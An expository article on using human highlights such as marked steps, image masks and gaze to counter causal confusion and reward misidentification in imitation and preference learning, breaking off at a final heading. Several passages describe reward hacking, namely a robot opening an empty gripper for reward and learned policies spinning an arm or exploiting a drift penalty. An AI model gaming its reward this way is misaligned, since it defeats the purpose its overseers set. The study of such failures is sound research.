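# How human highlights of important moments can mislead a learning system

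## Highlights as training signals

People who train AI systems usually give feedback on a whole result. They pick the better of two answers, or they record themselves doing a task for a system to copy. Some methods also collect highlights, which mark the parts of an input or episode that mattered. A person can make a highlight explicitly, by marking a time step, an image region or some words, or implicitly, when an eye tracker records where they look while acting. Highlights are one kind of localized feedback, which is any training signal attached to part of an input or episode rather than the whole. Researchers collect highlights partly to speed up learning, since a mark carries more information than a single verdict. They also hope to correct systems that give the right answers in training for the wrong reason, a fault that a verdict on the whole result does not expose.

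### The brake-light example

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of that fault. Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive a car from recordings of a human driver. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both match the recordings closely, but on the road B drives well and A does not. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

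A's training error stays low because a driver holds the brake down over many consecutive video frames, so a lit indicator in one frame predicts braking in that frame almost perfectly. Predicting braking from the light fails only at the start of each stop, but the start matters most when the network is driving. Nobody has touched the brake yet, so the light is off, the network does not brake, and the light stays off.

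The brake light is a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies the right answer or good behaviour in the training data without being the reason for it. Causal confusion means learning to act on a spurious correlate instead of the true cause of the demonstrator's action, which here is the pedestrian in front of the car. De Haan and colleagues point out the odd symptom that the network with more information performs worse. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern as low error on recorded data but poor performance once the system acts for itself.

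### Behaviour cloning, distribution shift and learned rewards

Both networks in the example learn by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The training data are pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts a policy $\pi$, a function from observations to actions, to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

$$L(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi(o_i),a_i\big)$$

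where $\ell$ measures how far the predicted action is from the real one. No term in this formula refers to the demonstrator's reasons. A policy that watches the light and a policy that watches the road score almost the same.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trains on and the data it receives in use. A network that sorts photographs can often rely on a spurious correlate without harm, because new photographs from the same source contain the same correlate. Relying on one is riskier in imitation learning, because the human's actions shape what the camera records next during the demonstrations, while the policy's own actions do so once it is driving. De Haan and colleagues attribute the problem to the previous state and action, which influence everything in the current observation. As a result, features that play no part in the driver's decision still correlate with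 it, but only while the human is in control.

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model, a network that assigns a score to each step, then learns to predict these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

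$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$, and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for one step. The probability depends only on the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards. Equal totals give one half, and a one-point lead for $\sigma^1$ gives about 0.73. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximize predicted reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same formula as the canonical reward model for language models, with two written answers in place of the clips.

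Summing the rewards in a clip discards timing. A three-step clip with rewards of 0, 0 and 3 has the same total as one with 1, 1 and 1, and Christiano and colleagues note that their formula in effect treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons therefore constrain the ranking of the clips but do not determine a unique reward for each step. This ambiguity leaves room for highlights to help, but also for causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) extend the idea of causal confusion from imitation learning to reward models, which can predict choices accurately partly by relying on a spurious correlate. The policy that maximizes such a reward then moves into situations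 that the compared clips never covered, which is again distribution shift.

### The confounded Atari test

De Haan and colleagues measured the brake-light problem in three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained behaviour-cloning policies on two versions of each game, one with the original screen and one, which they called confounded, with the previous action shown as a small white number in the lower left corner. The demonstrations and network architecture were the same for both. Players tend to repeat an action over several frames, so a policy can predict the demonstrator's actions well by copying the number. When the policy itself plays, the number shows the policy's own last action, and copying it doesn't help it choose the next one.

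All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the policies trained on the plain screen approached the demonstrator's score. The policies trained with the number needed far more demonstrations to get that close, or never did. In Pong, the policy trained with the number predicted held-out actions better than the one trained on the plain screen, but played worse.

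Park and colleagues extended the test to 27 games in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021). In confounded Pong, they found that accuracy on held-out demonstrations did not track the game score, so the usual way of choosing the best version of a network does not reveal the problem. The number lowers scores much more in some games than in others. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues ran plain behaviour cloning on both versions of 15 games. The average score fell from 734 to 263 in Demon Attack and from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert, but only from 22.4 to 22.1 in Freeway.

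The experiment is artificial in that the researchers added the number to the screen themselves, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) observes. That paper studies a version that arises without such an addition, the copycat problem, in which a policy that receives a history of observations infers the previous action and repeats it. De Haan and colleagues had already pointed to signs of this in Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game GTA V, where a policy with access to the car's past positions fitted held-out demonstrations better than one without, yet collided almost twice as often. The number on the screen is therefore best read as a controlled stand-in for a fault that also occurs naturally.

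*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes intervention as a remedy. Switching the brake light on and off by hand and watching whether the driver brakes would show whether the light causes the braking. In practice, the method trains a single network to act on any of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features in an observation. It then finds the right subset either by letting the network play and comparing the scores, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree. Both approaches require more than a fixed set of recordings. A highlight might serve the same purpose with less effort, because a person can supply it along with the ordinary feedback.

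### Kinds of highlight

Marking time steps works well with comparisons between clips. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), a person picks the better of two clips and then marks the steps in both that mattered for the choice. Each clip's marks are stored as a string of zeros and ones, one per step. Karalus took the idea from teachers, who often point out the essential features of a task to a student. The person marks whole steps rather than individual readings because a robot's raw state can mix data from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors, and few people could say which reading mattered.

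Highlights on images usually take the form of a mask. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes users marking which regions of a picture are relevant and which are not, which the system stores as a grid of zeros and ones over the pixels.

Text highlights work in much the same way. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked in a language model's answers and to tick reasons from a list. The annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones across 277 answers.

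Recording gaze requires an eye tracker. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) built the *Atari-HEAD* dataset by recording four people playing 20 games for 117 hours and sampling their eye positions 1,000 times a second. Researchers usually blur each fixation into a soft-edged spot, because the eye takes in a small area and the tracker has some error. The result is a gaze mask, a heat map over the image.

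People mark time steps, regions and text deliberately, when asked what mattered, whereas their gaze is a by-product of acting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues consider this the main advantage of gaze, since demonstrators have to look at the screen anyway and recording their gaze takes no extra effort from them. Decision time can be a by-product too. Zhang and colleagues made the game Frostbite wait for the player at every frame and logged how long each decision took. A simple position took 217 milliseconds and one fixation, while a complicated one took 1,158 milliseconds and a series of eye movements. They suggest that long pauses may indicate critical moments.

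The highlights people mark deliberately are incomplete. When several of CH-Wang's annotators worked on the same answers, they agreed moderately on which answer was better but hardly at all on the exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues do not read this as open disagreement, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every good and bad passage. For the same reason, the lack of a mark is not evidence that a passage was fine.

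Gaze marks whatever drew the eye, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit that experts sometimes look at distractions. Timing is also a problem because people take about a quarter of a second to react. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a player at the game's normal speed responded 17 frames after the frame that called for the action. A recording at that speed pairs the action with the wrong frame, so Zhang's team made the game wait for the player.

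### Gaze, attention weights and saliency maps

The word "attention" often refers to any of three quantities, but only one, human gaze, comes from a person. Gaze measures where someone's eyes pointed, and it exists whether or not there is a model.

Attention weights are numbers inside a neural network that set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next computation. The network gives each part $i$ a score $e_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, $\alpha_i=\exp(e_i)/\sum_k \exp(e_k)$. A large weight means that a lot passes through at that point in the network, but the output does not necessarily depend on it. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), compared attention weights with direct measures of importance, such as the change in the output after they removed a word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarizes their finding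 that the two are often uncorrelated and that a completely different set of weights can often produce the same prediction. Later work has disputed how far this undermines attention as an explanation, but not that the two quantities differ.

A saliency map is an estimate, computed from a model, of how much each part of the input affects the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced a widely used version for image classifiers. Take the score $S_c(I)$ that the network gives to class $c$ for an image $I$. Near a particular image $I_0$, a linear function approximates it:

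$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The size of each entry of $w$ shows how much slightly changing the corresponding pixel would change the score. The map is a picture of these sizes, and computing it needs no human marks.

The vocabulary varies across fields. In vision science, a saliency model predicts where people will look, and Zhang and colleagues use "saliency map" for a predicted distribution of human gaze. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) divides such models into networks trained on recorded human attention, whose maps mostly follow distance from the centre of the picture, and older detectors that calculate local contrast. Imitation-learning papers also use the term "spatial attention map" for the average strength of a network's internal activations at each location, calculated without attention weights or gradients.

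Many methods train a model so that its internal map of which parts of the input matter looks more like human highlights. If that map consists of attention weights, the match can improve while the model's output still depends on something else.

### What a highlight could settle

A highlight is meant to show the learner which of many correlated features to use. In the car, the driver looks at the pedestrian rather than the dashboard light. In confounded Atari, the player watches the game and ignores the number in the corner. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use gaze in this way. Training a policy to rely on the regions a person looked at should make it depend less on the light or the number, because both lie elsewhere in the image.

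A highlight marks a place or a time, but not what was important there. Stammer and colleagues compare saliency maps to a child who points at something but cannot say why it is relevant. Suppose a network has to recognize scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, and every large cube in its training pictures is grey. The network may learn to rely on the grey colour. Its saliency map will still fall on the cube, which is the right object, and a mask drawn by a person would cover the same pixels. Neither the map nor the mask can convey that the network should ignore the colour.

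Highlighting time steps has the same limitation. The frames in which the driver brakes are also the frames in which the brake light on the dashboard is on, so giving them extra weight may strengthen the wrong rule. Marking the pedestrian works better because it excludes the dashboard, but it doesn't show whether the network should respond to the pedestrian's distance or the colour of their coat. A highlight can rule out a spurious correlate that appears elsewhere in the image or at another time. If the correlate is in the same marked spot as the true cause, however, several rules still fit both the labels and the marks, and the learner needs other information to choose between them.

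## What a highlight rules out and what it leaves open

### A cup, a gripper and a lamp

In a small worked example, a robot has to put a cup on a coaster, and a learner has to infer the reward from episodes a person has judged good. Three events occur exactly once in every good episode. The cup comes to rest on the coaster (A) and the gripper opens (B) at the same time step, and a lamp in the room blinks (C) at another step. The person cares only about A.

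Suppose the reward is linear in the events, so that an episode in which they occur $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ times earns

$$R=w_A n_A+w_B n_B+w_C n_C$$

A good episode must total 1, so $w_A+w_B+w_C=1$. Infinitely many combinations of weights satisfy this. The learner uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent also reaches if all the weights start at zero. For a fixed total, that sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, so each event gets a weight of 1/3.

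Now the person marks the release step. The simplest way to use the mark is to require that step to earn the whole reward and the other steps to earn none. This gives $w_A+w_B=1$ and $w_C=0$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both equations are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The mark rules out the lamp but raises the gripper's weight from 1/3 to 1/2.

The rise matters once a policy starts to maximize the reward. A policy that ignores the cup and opens an empty gripper 25 times earns 12.5, while placing the cup earns 1. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Although the person marked the right step, the mark raised the reward for this trick from 8.3 to 12.5.

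The even split between A and B also depends on how the robot's sensors encode them. Suppose the gripper's opening registers twice as strongly as the cup's coming to rest, perhaps because the gripper has its own sensor and the cup is only a few pixels in a camera image. The condition at the marked step becomes $w_A+2w_B=1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are $w_A=1/5$ and $w_B=2/5$. The gripper then contributes $2\times 2/5=4/5$ of the reward at the marked step, and 25 empty openings earn a total reward of 20.

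One more clip, showing an empty gripper opening and labeled 0, would force $w_B$ to be 0 under either encoding and move all the weight to A. Without the mark, the same clip would leave half the reward on the lamp.

| Training signal | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | 25 empty openings earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good episodes only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8.3 |
| Release step marked | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 12.5 |
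| Release step marked, B encoded twice as strongly | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 20 |
| Empty-gripper clip, no mark | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Release step marked, plus empty-gripper clip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp step marked by mistake | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every row of the table, a good episode totals exactly 1, so testing the reward on more good episodes would not reveal which row the learner had reached. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a general form of this limit from Lin and colleagues, that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. It also describes the "Whac-a-Mole" effect that Li and colleagues documented in 2023, in which suppressing one spurious correlate makes a model rely more on another, and notes that no theory yet explains when this happens. A simple version occurs in the cup example because the total reward is fixed,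 so whatever the lamp loses goes to the other events, with half going to the gripper.

### Three ways to build a highlight into the loss

A neural network has no short list of events with weights attached, so a training method has to connect the mark to the network some other way. Most methods add a term to the ordinary loss on the labels:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}(f(x),y)+\lambda L_{\text{highlight}}$$

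Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, $y$ is the label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the highlight. The highlight $h$ is 1 at each marked position and 0 elsewhere. $M(x)$ is a map of how much each position affects the network's output, such as a saliency map. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position.

Matching pushes the network's map towards the highlight:

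$$L_{\text{match}}=\lVert M(x)-h\rVert^2$$

As with attention weights, the map can match the human's mark closely while the output depends on something outside it. Matching the mark also requires the map to give every marked position equal importance, even when the mark is a loose box with irrelevant corners.

An outside penalty acts only on the unmarked part:

$$L_{\text{out}}=\lVert (1-h)\odot M(x)\rVert^2$$

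Penalizing a network for relying on input outside the highlight leaves it free to use anything inside the highlight in any way. The penalty also depends on a map of which inputs the network relies on, so it misses any reliance that the map fails to register.

Masked training does without a map. It replaces everything outside the mark with a neutral filler $\bar x$, such as the average colour of the data, and asks for the right label anyway:

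$$L_{\text{mask}}=L_{\text{label}}\big(f(h\odot x+(1-h)\odot\bar x),\,y\big)$$

The network must now be able to answer from the marked part alone. But it still trains on complete inputs through $L_{\text{label}}$, and the extra term does not stop it from using the unmarked part of those inputs. Training only on masked inputs would not solve this either, because the network would never learn how to treat the unmarked part. In the cup example, a learner trained only on the release step would give the lamp a weight of zero merely because it is biased toward small weights.

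All three couplings can remove the lamp. None of them chooses between the cup and the gripper, because both events lie inside the mark.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared masked training, matching and the outside penalty on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. In training, an irrelevant feature predicted the type of clothing, for instance a coloured square in the top left corner or the kind of scene in the background. At test time they assigned this feature at random. Masked training raised average accuracy on that test by up to 4.8 percentage points. Matching and the outside penalty increased the share of saliency falling on the clothing by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. All these accuracy gains are probably larger than they would be in practice, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each $\lambda$ by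 accuracy on that same test, which someone who did not know about the irrelevant feature could not do.

### Penalizing gradients outside the mark

The outside penalty in its best-known form comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Their map is the input gradient, the same kind of derivative that Simonyan and colleagues used for saliency maps. With $\hat y_{nk}$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on example $n$, and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the loss is

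$$L=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big((1-h_{nd})\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards right answers, the second penalizes sensitivity to each unmarked feature $d$, and the last keeps the parameters small. An example without an annotation adds nothing to the second term.

Ross and colleagues considered also encouraging large gradients inside the mark but decided against it. A network that makes a high-confidence prediction has small gradients even at the features it relies on, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the unmarked features, since human annotations can be imprecise.

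Their clearest demonstration uses images of five by five pixels. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule classifies every image correctly, and the network learned the corner rule each time they trained it. When they penalized it for using the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. The switch required annotations on about 5% of the images, or only 50 images if every batch included some annotated ones.

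A second test, Decoy MNIST, puts a small grey patch in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade indicates the digit in training but is random at test time. With plain training, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training data but 55% on the test data. Penalizing sensitivity to the patch raised test accuracy to about 96%, roughly what the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

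Held-out data that contain the same correlate are a poor guide to choosing $\lambda_1$, just as they were a poor guide in confounded Pong. Ross and colleagues therefore advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are of similar size.

The gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to one input. A network's response to the patch could rise like a staircase, flat at every shade in the training data and steep in between. Its gradient with respect to the patch would then be zero at every training image, and the penalty would miss the dependence. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses this by perturbing the area outside the highlight and penalizing the largest gradient found near each training image. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 22% with plain training, 85% with the penalty of Ross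 and colleagues and 95% with the strictest version of the new penalty. So some of the dependence that the original penalty leaves in place is due to poor measurement, and a better estimate of sensitivity can correct it. The choice between the cup and the gripper is a different problem, because the highlight itself contains too little information to settle it.

### Why fewer candidate models need less data

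Besides steering a network away from a correlate, a highlight can reduce the number of labels that training needs. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, give a theoretical account. They treat an explanation as a constraint, for example that the gradient at certain features must be close to zero, and measure how badly a model violates it on average. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all candidate models and $\mathcal F_\tau$ the subset whose average violation is at most $\tau$. Training uses $n$ labelled examples and $k$ examples with explanations, and picks the model $\hat f$ that makes the fewest errors on the labels while keeping its violation on the $k$ examples within $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

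$$\mathrm{err}(\hat f)\le \mathrm{err}(f^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k})+2R_n(\mathcal F_{\tau+\varepsilon_k})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The left side is the model's error on new data. On the right, $f^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}$ is the best model that satisfies a slightly stricter version of the constraint. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on $n$ examples. When it is high, a good fit to the training data is weak evidence of low error on new data. The quantity $\varepsilon_k$ allows for having checked the constraint on only $k$ examples, and it shrinks as $k$ grows if this type of constraint generalizes to new examples.

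Without explanations, the usual bound has the same form but contains $\mathrm{err}(f^*)$, the error of the best model in all of $\mathcal F$, and $R_n(\mathcal F)$, the complexity of $\mathcal F$. Replacing $\mathcal F$ with a smaller set lowers the complexity term, so fewer labels give the same guarantee. For linear models with many inputs, requiring the weights to point within an angle $\tau$ of the right direction multiplies that term by roughly $\tau$, so an angle of 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, makes it about ten times smaller. For networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, the constraint improves on the standard bound only if $\tau$ is below $2B/3m$, where $B$ limits the total size of the output weights.

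The constraint can do harm through the first term. If it excludes every good model, the best one left may be poor, and more labels will not help because that term does not depend on $n$. Pukdee and colleagues allow for explanations that even the best model violates a little, in which case setting $\tau$ too low would exclude that model. In experiments on YouTube and Yelp comments, they took their explanations from crude rules, such as checking for the word "delicious", and their method still beat the alternatives in most settings. They expect explanations to help mainly when labels are scarce.

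When Ross and colleagues penalized the network for relying on anything except the corners of the five-by-five images, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while plain training needed almost 10,000. When they penalized it for relying on the corners, accuracy was lower than with plain training until the dataset was large enough. The network could still learn a good rule, that the top pixels differ, but this rule was probably harder to learn because the top pixels can differ in 24 ways and the corners can match in only four.

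The bound applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, which is an important limit when studying causal confusion. Every reward in the cup table has zero error on good episodes, including the one that depends only on the lamp, so they are all equally good by the bound's standard. The theorem can explain why highlights reduce the number of labels needed, but it guarantees nothing about what happens when a policy starts opening an empty gripper.

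### When the highlight is inaccurate

Marks drawn by people, or by software that imitates them, often have the wrong outline. Adachi and Yamaguchi (2022) argue in *Learning Robust Convolutional Neural Networks with Relevant Feature Focusing via Explanations* that, with such marks, it is better to penalize a network's heat map only where it falls outside the marked region than to make the map match the region. Their method, Relevant Feature Focusing, applies this penalty to heat maps computed from several layers of the network. They reason that a network made to match a faulty mark exactly will reproduce its faults, and that a mark gives every pixel inside it the same weight even though some matter more than others.

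The outside penalty tolerates a highlight that covers too much, but not one that leaves out part of the object. If the annotator marks a background pixel by mistake, the matching loss adds $(M-1)^2$, which pushes the network to rely on the background, while the outside penalty adds nothing. If the annotator misses a pixel of the object, both losses push its importance down.

Adachi and Yamaguchi tested this on handwritten digits filled with one texture and placed on another. In training, each digit always had the same type of background, and at test time the background was random. They gave the method human-quality masks for a few images per digit and trained a second network to draw masks for the rest. They also compared the method with an existing design, the attention branch network, which also matches the mark but uses a map from a separate module, so that the matching interferes less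 with the features used for the prediction. Plain training without highlights scored 30.8%.

| Masks supplied per digit | Outside penalty | Matching, absolute error | Matching, squared error | Attention branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 45.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 52.1% | 51.5% | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 56.7% | 53.4% | 45.4% | 43.4% |
| 20 | 53.9% | 55.0% | 47.8% | 44.3% |
| 50 | 51.8% | 46.3% | 47.5% | 45.4% |
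| All | 46.4% | 43.2% | 42.5% | 53.2% |

With imperfect masks, the outside penalty clearly beats squared-error matching and the attention branch. It has only a small lead over absolute-error matching and sometimes does worse. When every image has an accurate mask, the attention branch does best. The outside penalty scores higher with machine-drawn masks than with exact ones. Adachi and Yamaguchi suggest that machine-drawn masks are more informative because they contain a graded importance value for each pixel, but measuring how much the masks' content contributes would require a control with random highlights.

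Ghitu and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they deliberately corrupted their annotations. Their masks cover the part to ignore, so enlarging a mask is like drawing too tight a highlight around the part that matters. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, and shrinking them had very little effect. Medical imaging researchers now use the outside penalty for a related reason. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained networks on chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around 14 kinds of abnormality. A box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, and making the saliency map fill the box would teach the network to treat that tissue as evidence, so they penalize only the share of strong saliency that falls outside the box. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, likewise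 trained with boxes that included background and obtained models that focused on the objects themselves.

Another result from the textured digits is relevant to the clip of the empty gripper. Adachi and Yamaguchi varied how often the training background broke the pattern. When it never did, plain training scored 31.3% and the outside penalty 46.7%. When a fifth of the training images drew their background from a random class, plain training scored 99.4% and the penalty 99.5%. That many counterexamples solved the problem almost completely, so the highlights added almost nothing.

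### Correlates inside the marked region

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, doubt that adding a highlight term to the loss works well at all. The gradient of the label term and that of the highlight term can point in opposite directions, and the network then makes little progress on either. Their method alternates between the two goals. It first updates the whole network on the labels in the usual way. Then it runs the image through the network's early layers $g$ twice, once complete and once with everything outside the highlight blanked out, and trains a small extra layer $m$ to make the results similar:

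$$L_{\text{feat}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(h\odot x))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(m(g(x)))\big)$$

Softmax turns each set of features into positive numbers that add up to one, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such sets are. Only $m$ changes in this stage, so it learns to filter out whatever the unmarked part of the image contributes.

Tao and Shokri worked with very small datasets. One task was to tell apart two blue songbirds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, which differ mainly in beak size. The highlight was a small square over the beak. With 60 training images, plain training reached 68% and their method reached 86%. In another task, deciding whether a triangle points up or down, 50 images with highlights gave 84%, while 200 images without them gave 83%. Pukdee and colleagues predict this kind of reduction in the number of labels needed.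 The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues often did no better than plain training on these small datasets, although it had succeeded on Decoy MNIST, where training data were plentiful.

They then added spurious correlates to the training images, such as a green square for one bird and a red square for the other, and tested on clean images. Their method scored 88% on the birds, against 70% for plain training and 73% for the gradient penalty. But the squares still lowered its accuracy in a task with simple drawings of foxes and cats and 1,000 training images, where it scored 90% when trained without added squares and 73% when trained with them.

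These tests leave out the hardest case, a correlate inside the highlight. Tao and Shokri made sure that the added squares never covered the marked region, although a square could lie arbitrarily close to it. Every correlate in the experiment was therefore outside the highlight, like the lamp. A coloured dot on the beak, like the gripper, would remain after the rest of the picture was blanked out, and the extra layer would learn to pass it on along with the beak.

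The experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues comes closer to the gripper case. Besides the corner square and the background, they tested a colour tint over the whole image, so the clothing still carried the tint when it was cut out. Masked training, the strongest method for the corner square, gave weaker and less consistent gains here. Matching and the outside penalty did relatively better than before, but their gains were still small and inconsistent. This case is still milder than the gripper's, because the tint also covers the unmarked background, where a penalty can act on it, whereas the gripper opens only at the marked step.

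## Marked time steps and attention weights in reward learning

A reward model has to turn a single preference between two clips into a number for every time step. In robot experiments, each clip often lasts 50 or 100 steps. Even in the cup-and-gripper example, which had only three events, infinitely many ways of dividing the reward fitted the data. Reinforcement learning researchers call the choice between such divisions the credit assignment problem. A person could narrow the choice by marking the decisive steps. Other methods try to get the same information from a neural network's attention weights, without asking a person.

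### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien and colleagues studied reward learning without marked time steps, under otherwise favorable conditions. Their simulated robots had three tasks: moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth (Feeding) and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward, so a program could compare episodes and label the better one without error. To vary the quality of the episodes, they replaced between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. The largest dataset contained every possible pair of 324 episodes, or 52,326 comparisons. A small network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on that reward for a million steps.

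| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the bad policy it produced above the good one, so weak optimization does not explain these failures. In Reacher, the bad policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the good one scored 3.4, while their true scores were −42.7 and −5.6.

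The Reacher policy folds the arm and spins it as fast as it can. In the training episodes, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, so the network learned to reward rotation speed slightly. This did little harm at the speeds in the training data, but the policy reached far higher speeds, where the reward for speed outweighed everything else. In Feeding, the network learned to reward the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The two agree as long as the spoon approaches from the front, as in most training episodes. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference keeps increasing the reward, so the robot moves the spoon behind the patient's head.

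Tien and colleagues then removed distractor features from the input. These are readings that the true reward ignores, such as joint angles and rotation speeds in Reacher. The Reacher policy improved greatly, and the more distractors they left in, the worse it got. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error there involves the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does use. Deleting every distractor is equivalent to a perfect highlight on the relevant readings. It stopped the spinning, but it gave the network no information about how the remaining readings should affect the reward.

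In one simulation, noisy preferences made the trained policies much worse in a way that ordinary testing misses. Choices followed the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so close comparisons were sometimes mislabelled and just under 3% of the labels were wrong. The reward models were still at least as accurate on new comparisons as those trained with perfect labels. Tien and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards by EPIC distance, where 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies. On the states in the Feeding comparisons, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies went on to visit, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

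In the last condition, the reward model could not observe the food in the Feeding task, although the preferences depended on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing readings harmed the reward model, not the policy's ability to act. The states and actions of the policy trained on the learned reward also moved much further from those in the comparisons, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence rising from 4.7 to 45.7. When training penalized this drift, the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well, and its performance got worse.

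### A correlate that arrives together with success

Spinning is wrong at every moment of an episode, so marking the right moment might help against it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) includes a harder case in its set of six small grid worlds. The reward model learns offline, meaning from a fixed collection of episodes. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stands still. In a good episode, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so the water becomes calm only once the agent has succeeded. A reward for calm water fits these episodes, but an agent can earn it by stopping anywhere.

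Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring episodes to a tenth of the data because failures are expensive to collect in the real world. In the simplest task, standard reward learning with 300 comparisons averaged a return of 12.9, with a standard deviation of 8.2 over five runs. The spread was large because some runs learned to reward the goal and others learned to reward the water. The researchers' own method, IMPEC, selects the episodes whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty and sorts them into a single order, so if A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C. With the same number of questions, IMPEC averaged 18.1, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

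The statistical support for this is modest. In a further test with 25 runs of each method, failures fell from six to two, a difference that chance would produce about 8% of the time. Every method did badly on the task of going to a particular door. More data also helped, but standard learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC, five times the total allotted to IMPEC.

Comparisons that include episodes in which the agent stops in the wrong place can solve the water problem. Marking the decisive step could not solve it, because the water is calm at that step. Chen and colleagues did not collect marks, but their task would be a good test for any method that uses them.

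### Training a reward model on marked steps

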